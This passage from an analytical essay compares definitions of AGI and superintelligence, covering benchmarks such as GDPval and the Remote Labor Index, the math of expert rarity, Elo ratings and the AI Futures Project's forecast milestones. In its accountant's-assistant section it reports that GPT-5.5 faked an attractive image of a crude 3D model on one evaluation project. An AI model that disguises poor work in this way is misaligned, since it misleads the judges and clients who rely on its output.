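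The bar is higher than "well-educated" suggests, because 100% requires mastery of everything tested, which many people with degrees lack. It is lower than Miessler's in another respect, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised know-how and say that the score does not directly predict automation. A system, like a well-educated historian, could reach 100% without knowing how to file a company's tax return.

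### OpenAI's charter and the higher bars

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a higher standard for AGI than its chief executive's remark. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes the charter's definition as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only equalled people would not qualify, nor would one that needed constant supervision. Read literally, the definition covers work such as nursing and plumbing as well as office work.

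But the charter does not specify which humans the systems must outperform, or how to measure "most". Counting by wages would give more weight to surgeons and bankers, while counting by hours would give more to cleaners and shop assistants. When the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence replied that the model could not yet do several useful things that people do, such as manage a profitable vending machine. That is a good objection to a definition that requires "virtually all" cognitive tasks, but a critic would need many more examples to show that the model fails a definition that requires only "most" work.

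According to *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term from jasmi.news, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly says AGI is reached when OpenAI has systems that can produce $100 billion in profits. This is easy to measure, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

METR itself uses "AGI" only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months. An average knowledge worker could not meet that standard even in one field, let alone in most of them.

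### What the bar for AGI implies for ASI

Miessler himself has switched between the average worker and the expert as the standard for AGI. In *My Updated Definitions of AGI vs. ASI*, published on June 20, 2026, he defined AGI as AI as good as a human expert and ASI as AI better than any human expert. He placed current systems below both, though he thought they were "already flirting with AGI". Nineteen days later, in *I Think AGI Just Happened*, he returned to defining AGI as a system that can replace an average knowledge worker, and was 85% sure that one had arrived.

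The system was Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that lets employees assign work to Claude, Anthropic's AI, in the messaging program Slack. The product was new to him, but his conclusion also depended heavily on the lower bar, since software that could replace an average office coordinator would still fail June's definition. His evidence was also thin. He had read Anthropic's documentation and watched its webinar, and his main example was an imaginary employee called Chris, whose manager has Claude study 13 years of Chris's emails and take over all his work. That might work, but the essay doesn't report anyone trying it.

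Each version puts ASI in a different place.

| Source | AGI | ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Miessler, *RAID* | Replaces an $80,000 worker of 2022; higher levels reach the ablest people in history | Smarter than any human, and more besides |
| Miessler, *A Possible Path to ASI* | Does most cognitive tasks as well as a US knowledge worker of 2022 | Anything above that level |
| Miessler, June 2026 | As good as a human expert | Better than any human expert |
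| Miessler, July 2026 | Replaces an average knowledge worker | Not restated |
| Thompson | Performs like a median human | Performs like an expert in practically any field |
| Genewein and colleagues | Median human level on most cognitive tasks | Better than large groups of experts |

The second entry, from the notes to Miessler's podcast *A Possible Path to ASI*, is the strangest. If ASI is whatever surpasses an average knowledge worker, there is no gap between AGI and ASI, and a program slightly better than that worker at most things is superintelligent. Miessler presumably didn't mean that, since his glossary has five levels of AGI, and the fifth is equivalent to an employee of the calibre of Isaac Newton or John von Neumann.

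The definitions also conflict at the expert level. Alan Thompson, in *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, defines ASI as a machine that performs like an expert in practically any field. Under Miessler's June 2026 definition, much the same machine would be an AGI, and Genewein and colleagues would place it between the two. So a prediction that ASI will follow AGI within a year could refer to very different amounts of progress: from the average worker to the expert, from the expert to the best person alive, or from the average person to something better than a whole research field.

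### Doing tasks and holding a job

An accountant reconciles bank statements and works out what a delivery van is now worth. She also has to notice that a client's figures look odd, remember that they looked odd last year, and know whom to ask. Calculators and spreadsheets have long beaten people at single tasks, but they can't do her whole job. Miessler therefore wrote of a cognitive "role" in his June definitions. He says a job like hers consists of hundreds or thousands of small tasks that constantly change.

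*agi (disambiguation)* holds that most jobs are more than bundles of tasks, since they require initiative, relationships and adapting to change. One could reply that noticing odd figures, for example, is just another task, and that a job is therefore only a long list of tasks. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because even if a job is only a list, nobody has ever written the whole list down, and testers can only test the tasks they have listed.

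The tasks in a job that nobody lists tend to be the awkward ones. *Artificial Expert Expanded Narrow Intelligence and Proto-AGI*, a forum essay, gives the example of supermarket self-checkout. Machines have taken over nearly all of the scanning, but the shop still needs a member of staff nearby to deal with missing barcodes, crushed tomatoes and angry customers.

Small failure rates also add up when tasks depend on one another. Suppose that closing a company's monthly accounts takes 20 steps, and a program gets each right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A program that can detect and repair its own errors will do better, just as a person does by rereading her work.

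The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of jobs that machines can perform acceptably. This requires a way of counting jobs. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten about AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a commenter asked whether that meant 90% of individual positions or 90% of job types, and what it means to "replace" a worker.

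The second question affects Miessler's definition. Suppose software can do 80% of the work of each of ten accountants. It can't do any one accountant's whole job, but the remaining work would fill only two full-time posts, so the firm could dismiss eight people. Has the software replaced eight knowledge workers or none? Miessler's example of Chris suggests he means a whole job, but his forecasts of mass layoffs would come true on either reading.

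Forecasters' answers have also depended on this wording. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The median date for occupations was decades later. This is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably fill every occupation. The respondents may have pictured separate exercises when asked about tasks and real workplaces when asked about occupations. The gap is a reason to check the exact question behind any forecast of AGI, though the dates themselves are now mainly of historical interest.

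### Tests against professionals

Two benchmarks compare AI with paid professionals. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how it works. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, and a task takes a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical-equipment manufacturer must prepare a quotation from a price list and find the relevant health standards online. Professionals from the same field then compare the AI's work with a human's without knowing which is which, and either pick the better one or declare a tie.

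In the first results, reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Its successor, GPT-5.5, set a new record in April, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the tracking page *LLM Benchmark Watch* lists its score as 84.9%.

It helps to know what an equally good human would score. If two equally skilled professionals tie a fraction *t* of the time, each wins half of the rest, so each wins or ties

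(1 − t) / 2 + t = (1 + t) / 2

of the time. With 14% ties that comes to 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore well ahead of the professionals on these tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 had been behind them, since an equal can't score below 50%. But 74% does not mean that the model is better than 74% of professionals. It is a share of tasks, not of people.

GDPval leaves out much of what makes a job hard. The AI gets a single set of instructions with all the information it needs, and it can't ask the client questions. It doesn't have to search through irrelevant files or keep company policies in mind. The score also treats all losses alike, so a report that loses for its ugly layout counts the same as one that loses for a made-up figure. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about what keeps the graders from being swayed by appearances. This could matter, because Claude Opus 4.1 was especially strong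 on formatting and slide layout.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, instead uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects cover 23 fields of work and more than 6,000 hours of labour. They took the freelancers 29 hours on average. One asked for a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, and another for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

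The best rate was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the newest results: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5's rate is about 38 of the 240 projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

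Some of the sixfold increase comes from better working conditions for the AI, not from progress in the models. In the first round, each model had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Models now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it approves it or the budget runs out. The new conditions seem fair, because an architect would not normally be judged on what she could draw in an hour without her tools.

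The index also has large gaps. It leans heavily towards design, video and audio because judges must be able to see or hear the results. An average office worker could do very few of the projects, and most specialists couldn't do the ones outside their own field. A low score therefore shows that a system falls short of specialists, but it doesn't show that the system falls short of an average knowledge worker.

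GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Someone could reasonably say that AGI had arrived if they defined it by GDPval, or that it was nowhere near if they defined it by the Remote Labor Index. Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, expected this kind of disagreement. If AI abilities had improved evenly, from those of a schoolchild to those of a graduate, a system might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. Because they have improved unevenly, a system could meet some definitions years before others.

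There is some evidence of smoother progress. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 job tasks and found broad, continuous improvement, with few sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. But the study used text-based tasks that language models could attempt. Progress can be even across written work and still lag in drawing, listening and using specialised software, which the Remote Labor Index requires.

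On the index, the models also did no worse on projects that took people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. An employer who assumed that an AI could do the short jobs but not the long ones would often be wrong.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score on such tests would not mean AI could take over whole professions. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

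### An accountant's assistant

An AI assistant might match the median accountant on 95% of an accountant's tasks and fail on the other 5%, with no warning of which ones. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks a week, and each takes an accountant an hour. If the firm knew in advance which five would fail, an accountant could do just those in five hours. Because it doesn't, someone must check all 100. At 15 minutes each, checking takes 25 hours, and redoing the five failures brings the total to 30 hours.

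The firm has cut 100 hours of work to 30, so it may well need fewer accountants. But it still needs at least one, and most of the remaining time is spent checking because nobody knows where the errors are. Checking may also take longer than 15 minutes. On one project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge could discover this only by opening the model. A forged reconciliation could be just as hard to spot.

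If the assistant can only do accounts, it is a narrow system and could qualify as AGI only under Miessler's 2023 definition, which allows separate systems for separate departments. To test the other definitions fairly, we can suppose that it has the same record in every office occupation.

| Definition | Is it an AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Doubtful | A co-worker usually knows when to ask for help |
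| Miessler, 2023 and July 2026 | No, if "replace" means a whole job | Someone must still check everything |
| Miessler, *RAID* | At a lower level | A full replacement makes no more mistakes than the worker |
| Genewein and colleagues | Yes | 95% is "most" tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Can't tell | The score measures abilities, not occupational skill |
| OpenAI's charter | No | It equals people but does not outperform them |
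| METR | No | It is at the median, not at expert level |
| Miessler, June 2026 | No | It is neither an expert nor able to fill the role |

Miessler's glossary handles the case best, because it has levels for imperfect workers. At the first level, the system is only just worth having, because people must frequently correct it and steer it back to its task. At the second, it makes fewer and less damaging mistakes, but it doesn't fully replace the $80,000 worker until the third. The assistant belongs at the first or second level, depending on how serious its failures are. An employer would treat an invented invoice differently from a lost receipt, even though each counts as one failed task in a hundred.

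Whether the assistant counts as an AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition depends on why it fails. If it can't remember what a client told it last month, it loses marks for memory storage and is not an AGI. If it lacks some specialised knowledge of tax law, it may lose none. Two assistants with identical records at work could therefore get different scores. This is a weakness for employers deciding which one to hire, but it helps researchers see what to fix.

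The example is fair to the assistant because it assumes only that the assistant equals the median accountant on the 95%, including the ordinary mistakes that human accountants make. The assistant's failures on the other 5% are in addition to those mistakes.

### Is the average too low a bar?

Some people think a machine of average ability would not deserve so much attention. A commenter raised this objection to the forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, arguing that most of the interesting things humanity does are things most humans can't do. The commenter also argued that the dangers people had associated with AGI for years came from systems much more capable than an average person, so using the word for something weaker would confuse everyone who had read about those dangers.

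The post argues instead that "anything a human can do on a computer" is too high a standard for general intelligence, because people differ so much that meeting it requires the abilities of Einstein. Almost nobody would qualify, and perhaps nobody, since no one is world-class at everything. A definition is surely wrong if it excludes nearly all humans, the only generally intelligent beings we know of. In reply to the commenter, the author adds that Bostrom's warnings were about superintelligence, and suggests "weak ASI" for a system that equals the best humans.

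The commenter seems right about the terminology but underestimates how much an average machine could matter. Miessler's glossary describes a person out for a walk who sets 10,000 AI employees to work on a product that helps people find their keys. Each needs only ordinary competence, and together they could change the economy without a single brilliant idea. The commenter is more convincing about discovery, because 10,000 average physicists might never have come up with relativity.

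A low bar also has to allow for training. Another commenter pointed out that most people don't know the rules of chess, though we would expect an AGI to play a decent game, and proposed comparing it with the median human after a month of training. A month is enough for chess but not for accountancy. The post's author instead suggested "appropriate training", which the AI would also get if it needed it. For accountancy, that means years of study, which would make the median human a trained accountant. The bar would then be close to the one that Genewein and colleagues borrowed from the "Levels of AGI" ladder, the median of people who already have the skill.

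## Better than which humans, and by how much

Definitions of AGI differ on how ordinary the human in the comparison should be. Most definitions of ASI call for an exceptional human, but "better than the best humans" could mean better than the single most capable person, the best person in each field, an organised group, or people using AI. A machine might easily outperform the most capable person alive and still do worse than a well-run laboratory.

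### One best person or the best in each field

Suppose a doctor, a lawyer, an engineer and a machine all take tests in medicine, law and engineering, each marked out of ten.

| | Medicine | Law | Engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Lawyer | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Engineer | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Machine | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An AI can have a higher average across many subjects than any one person, even if someone beats it in each subject. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo drew this distinction to defend a forecast that AI would beat any human at writing practical plans by the end of 2025. He meant that the AI's plans would be better on average than any individual's across all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey, though a veteran of the shipping trade might still write a better plan for a shipping company.

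Most definitions of ASI seem meant to compare it with the best person in each field, even when the wording is loose. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming and writing (quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). He presumably means a laureate's level in each field, although the wording could also mean outperforming a single laureate, such as a chemist, in all of them, which would be easy. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that no human has ability of this kind, and that only a large group of top experts would have it, if they could be combined.

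If an ability follows a normal curve, the 99th percentile is about 2.3 standard deviations above the median, and the best of eight billion people is about 6.3 above it. On an IQ scale, the median is 100, the 99th percentile is about 135, and the best person is at about 195. Someone at the 99th percentile is therefore much further from the best person alive than from the median.

If ten fields were independent of one another, the chance of being in the top 1% in all ten would be

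0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

and the expected number of such people among eight billion would be less than one in ten billion. On that assumption, no one alive would match a system at that level in all ten.

But the *g* factor shows that abilities are not independent, which greatly changes the result. The table gives the expected number of people in the top 1% in every field, assuming that each ability follows a normal curve and every pair of fields has the same correlation.

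| Correlation between fields | Ten fields | A hundred fields |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.25 | About 90 | None |
| 0.5 | About 75,000 | About 200 |
| 1 | 80 million | 80 million |

A correlation of 0.5 between mental tests is plausible, given how much of the variation in scores *g* accounts for. Tens of thousands of people may therefore have the talent to reach the top 1% in ten different fields.

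Expertise takes time as well as talent. If it takes ten years to become a good surgeon and ten more to become a good patent lawyer, mastering ten such professions takes a century. Being in the top 1% of the population is also a low standard for an expert, because most people have never tried surgery or patent law. A system at expert level in every field would still exceed every individual, but mainly because no one lives long enough to master every field. Anyone who expects a machine to learn faster than people, or to learn many professions at once, should expect it to pass this test early.

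### Groups of experts

A group that only passes each question to the member best able to answer it will do exactly as well as the best person in each field. Groups do better than this when they can divide the work, combine their knowledge or catch one another's mistakes, but they can also do worse. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won an online game against more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote.

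Genewein and colleagues rule out such badly run groups. They define a collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve if its organisers could recruit anyone alive. The group could rely on one brilliant member or on a team of the ideal size, so it can't do worse than its best member.

Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI is demanding. The system must outdo a group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. If the group had 30,000 members, a system ten times faster would have to improve on 300,000 years of expert work in one year or less. Genewein and colleagues compare the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The summary at the end of their report is looser, and mentions only "thousands" of experts working for "years". A system could meet the summary's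 standard by outdoing 3,000 experts working for three years, which is only 9,000 years of work.

Ngo compares AI systems with humans by varying how long the humans have and how many of them work together. A *t*-AGI outperforms most experts at most kinds of cognitive work when each expert has time *t* to finish. A one-second AGI can recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions, a one-hour AGI can sit exams and give legal opinions, and a one-month AGI can found a start-up or write a new operating system. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI outperforms any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform the whole of humanity working together for a year.

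The notation has a small inconsistency. A one-hour AGI needs to beat only most experts, while a (1 hour, 1)-AGI must beat every individual, so specifying a group of one makes the definition stricter. The notation is still useful for comparing definitions. In Ngo's terms, Genewein and colleagues require roughly a (10 years, 30,000)-AGI, with extra conditions about speed and the date of the technology. Ngo's superintelligence must beat about 27,000 times as much human labour, done in a tenth of the time. Neither definition is stricter on every problem. Humanity would outperform the smaller group at anything it could split into millions of pieces, such as checking every bridge design in the world, but the smaller group, with ten years, might do better on a theory in which each idea depends on the one before.

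Ngo thinks anything beyond a year makes little difference, because people can almost always divide longer projects into parts. A commenter on his essay objected that becoming a surgeon, or learning higher mathematics from scratch, takes more than a year. An AI that could do every existing profession but couldn't learn a new one would leave people with a role in the economy. This seems right, and suggests that a test of superintelligence should include some learning that takes people many years.

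Another commenter asked when to start timing a task. The physicist Ed Witten can answer hard questions about string theory in a second, but only because he has spent decades thinking about it. The commenter had once spent a month or two puzzling over a new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), after which he could immediately list the consequences of a design change. Ngo replied that the fair comparison is the month of research, not a quiz on the particular questions an expert has been studying. That resolves the lidar case, but it makes the length of a task depend on what the person already knows, so two testers could reasonably describe the same question as a one-second task and a two-month task.

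### Why the opponents need a date

Human performance improves with better tools, so Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010, much as Miessler fixes his worker at 2022. Without a fixed date, people could match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. A group from 2010 would have computers, the internet and good textbooks, but Genewein and colleagues judge that it could not build an ASI within ten years.

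The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, compares AI with professionals of 2025. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …*, a forum post criticising one of its surveys, quotes the institute's conditions. The AI must be about as reliable as those professionals, and its computing must cost no more than one of them would earn in the same time. The cost condition matters because a system that needs a million dollars of computing to write a good contract has matched a lawyer's ability, but no client would hire it.

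One drawback of fixing a date for the human group is that the system may know things people discovered later. An encyclopedia printed in 2020 gives the mass of the Higgs boson, which physicists starting in 2010 needed about two years and the world's largest particle accelerator to find. Looking up the answer is far more than ten times faster, but the encyclopedia isn't intelligent. For a fair comparison, a tester would have to choose problems that were still unsolved when the system's training ended.

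It is also unclear how much the group may invent during the ten years. Real researchers who began with the technology of 2010 had built the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 by the end of 2020, although they had help from a decade of better computer chips. If the imaginary group may make its own tools, it could be much harder to beat than "2010 technology" suggests, but forbidding this would keep the experts from doing one of the things they are best at.

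### People assisted by AI

OpenAI instead compares superintelligence with humans who use AI. Its policy paper, released in April and introduced in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), opens by describing superintelligence as AI that can outperform "the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI", as quoted in Patheos' *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"*.

News reports changed OpenAI's comparison without saying so. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal*, described systems that outperform "the smartest humans", leaving out OpenAI's condition that those humans have help from AI. *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence* described AI that outperforms "the collective brilliance of humanity". The three versions set very different standards, since a machine that outperforms a physicist working alone might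 not outperform the same physicist with a good AI assistant, or the whole of humanity.

OpenAI's wording doesn't specify which AI the humans may use. If they have the assistants of April 2026, the standard is fixed and fairly clear. If they have whatever assistants are on sale at the time, the standard rises as better ones are released, and a system could be superintelligent in March but no longer qualify in June because a competitor had released something nearly as good. If they may use the superintelligence itself, they can submit its answers as their own, and the system could outperform them only if they made its work worse.

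Genewein and colleagues considered a definition close to this last possibility. Under their "human obsolescence" alternative, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They rejected it partly because it might be much harder to meet, since people could keep contributing something useful long after the system had surpassed every unaided group. They also thought readers would wrongly conclude that people would no longer matter, when people would still be needed to direct the system towards things they find worthwhile.

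Chess supports their first reason. In June 2005 the chess computer Hydra played six games against Michael Adams, one of the ten best players in the world, winning five and drawing one. That same year, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Kasparov later wrote that Hydra had been no match for a strong player with a weak laptop. At that time, a machine could be far better than a top grandmaster and still gain from human help. Today's programs are so strong that a person who overrules one is almost certainly making a mistake. For years before programs became that strong, they would have been superhuman by most definitions but would have failed the obsolescence test.

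Evidence from other tasks is less favorable to the test. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people and AI together did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better than the people.

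| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The two AI systems were equally accurate. People improved the results on birds but worsened them on hotel reviews, presumably because they could often tell when the AI was wrong only on birds. If the test is only whether human help improves the results, the hotel-review system passes, although it is wrong more than a quarter of the time. On such tasks, the alternative is easier to meet than Genewein and colleagues suppose.

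One could repair the test by requiring an ideal team, whose human members step in only when they will improve the answer. Such a team would never score below the AI alone, so the hotel-review system would pass only if it made no errors that people could learn to spot. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, similarly requires a superintelligence to be "efficient" relative to every human and human group. The system might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but no person should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low. Likewise, if someone can think of a strategy that seems better for the system's goals, that is evidence that the system will not follow a worse one.

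The experiments also used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about how people would work with much stronger ones. They do show that people assisted by AI do not always outperform AI alone. Anyone applying OpenAI's definition would therefore have to train the human team as well as choose its software.

### Any lead or a great one

Definitions differ as much on how large a lead the AI needs as on which humans it must beat. Under Morris and colleagues' definition, any lead is enough. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, sets a similarly low bar for a "superhuman" AI, which must do better than a human player in some games and never do worse. Human experts must also not judge its play to be below average among real people, who don't always behave as rationally as game theory assumes. An AI that met this second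 condition could qualify by narrowly winning one game and tying the rest.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires a system that "greatly exceeds" human performance. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter, uses the phrase "significantly outperform". Neither wording gives a number. Arbital calls a system "weakly superhuman" if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, and "strongly superhuman" if it beats all humans by a significant margin.

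Some tasks leave no room to greatly outperform humans. In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw, so even a superintelligence can do no better than a careful ten-year-old. Arbital therefore allows a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or "optimal" in each domain, where optimal means that no one could do better. Any definition that says both "greatly" and "all" needs this exception. Even Bostrom's "virtually all" would be hard to satisfy if people already did many ordinary tasks, such as adding up a restaurant bill, as well as possible.

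Chalmers defined three grades of machine intelligence in *The Singularity*. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The mouse comparison conveys that the lead should be huge, but no one can measure it, because no test would give informative scores for both a mouse and a physicist.

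The difference between AI+ and AI++ matters for Chalmers's argument about an intelligence explosion. Suppose that each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% more capable, on whatever scale is appropriate. After twenty generations, the machines will be 6.7 times as capable as at the start. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Machines that improve this way might reach AI+ and then stall long before AI++. Expecting machines to overtake the best human is therefore not enough reason to expect them to become far more capable than us.

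The lead can also be in speed or cost. Genewein and colleagues specify a factor of ten in time but give no number for how much better the results must be. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* holds cost equal by giving the agent and its opponents the same price caps, so neither can win by spending more. It also allows the best existing automated systems to replace human experts as the opponents. This could be practical for tests where software already outperforms people, but the definition then no longer guarantees a comparison with humans.

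### Measuring the lead in chess

Chess players have a scale that continues above the human range. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After each game a player's rating rises if the result was better than expected and falls if it was worse.

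| Lead in rating points | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human chess rating, 2,882, in 2014. Computer rating lists put recent versions of Stockfish at roughly 3,600 to 3,800. At 3,650, Stockfish would be 768 rating points above Carlsen at his best, and he could expect to score about 1.2 points in a hundred games, which might mean two draws and 98 losses.

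A direct match would be a poor way to measure a lead of this size, since a program that wins 98 games out of 100 looks almost the same as one that wins 99. The rating system avoids this problem by using intermediate opponents. If program A leads the best human by 400 points, and program B leads A by 400, then B leads the human by 800 even if they never play each other. Chess programmers can therefore keep measuring progress long after humans have stopped winning.

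The method has limits. The programs on the computer lists play almost entirely against one another, so nobody knows exactly how their ratings line up with human ones. Ratings at the top are also compressed, because the strongest programs mostly draw from the normal starting position, and two players who always draw with each other end up with the same rating. The method also needs a way to decide who won, which the rules of chess provide. Judges could compare legal briefs or engineering designs in pairs to produce ratings, but those ratings would depend on the judges' taste and ability.

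An Elo rating also doesn't measure how useful a lead is. An extra 768 points means near-certain victory in chess. A similarly reliable lead in writing invoices would be of very little use, because a slightly clearer invoice doesn't change how much the customer pays.

### The gap between professionals and top experts as a ruler

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", has proposed a way to compare AI with humans in every field. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will pass a series of milestones, each defined by which humans AI must outperform and by how much.

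| Milestone | Opponents | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The entire coding staff of a leading AI project | Equally productive |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The project's researchers, if all were as skilled as the best one | Equally good at choosing and interpreting experiments |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | The project's best researcher | Ahead by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
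| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good |
| ASI | The best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Ahead by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional |

To measure the gaps, the AI Futures Project imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths. It then asks how rare the AI's level of ability would be among them, and converts the rarity into standard deviations on a normal curve. An AI is a SIAR when

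s_AI − s_top = 2 × (s_top − s_median)

where each *s* is a number of standard deviations from the median. Since the median is at 0, the AI must be three times as far from the median as the top human is.

If the best of a thousand researchers is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is 9.3 above it, a level that about one researcher in 10²⁰ would reach. If the comparison is instead with the best of eight billion people, who is 6.3 standard deviations above the median, a SIAR has to be 18.9 above it. About one person in 10⁷⁹ would reach that level, so finding one would take nearly as many people as there are atoms in the observable universe.

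These numbers should not be taken too literally. No one has data on abilities so far from the median, and real skills may not follow a normal curve even near the top. The objection to an IQ of 1,000 also applies here, since we can infer little about what a system can do from how rare its ability would be among humans. The scale becomes more meaningful when each standard deviation has a known practical value. Suppose that the best researcher's experiments are four times as valuable as the median researcher's, and that value multiplies at a constant rate along the scale. A SIAR, whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median, would then run experiments 4² = 16 times as valuable as the best human's, which a company could at least check.

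The choice of "median professional" has a large effect on the threshold. In chess, suppose that rating points correspond evenly to standard deviations, and that the median professional is a grandmaster rated 2,500. Carlsen at his peak was 382 points better, so a superintelligent player would need to be twice that margin above him, at 2,882 + 2 × 382 = 3,646. Stockfish is at about that level. But grandmasters are already highly selected, so the gap between the median and the best player is small, which makes the test easy.

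The AI Futures Project recognises this problem and defines the median professional as the median of everyone who takes the SAT, the American university entrance exam, if they all had professional training in the task. If such people would reach a rating of 1,900, the gap is 982 points and the threshold rises to 4,846. That is almost 1,200 points above Stockfish, and a player with that lead would have to win nearly every game against it. Since Stockfish is very hard to beat from the normal starting position, perhaps no possible player could. The best possible chess program might then not count as superintelligent at chess. The measure would need Arbital's exception for optimal play, or at least a list of tasks on which it is possible to do much better than the best human.

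Both TED-AI and ASI also have a practical test, in which the system is placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. A TED-AI could then fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. An ASI could do the same jobs at the higher standard. The 95% threshold allows for some failures, but the test leaves out almost everything that people do in person.

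### A forecast and its definition

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a SAR in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that no one deliberately slows development substantially.

Here they describe a SAR as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The comparison is therefore with an organised group of humans who have no AI assistance. They describe a TED-AI as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is slightly stricter than the earlier model's standard of "at least as good".

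Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress in AI about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of this below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

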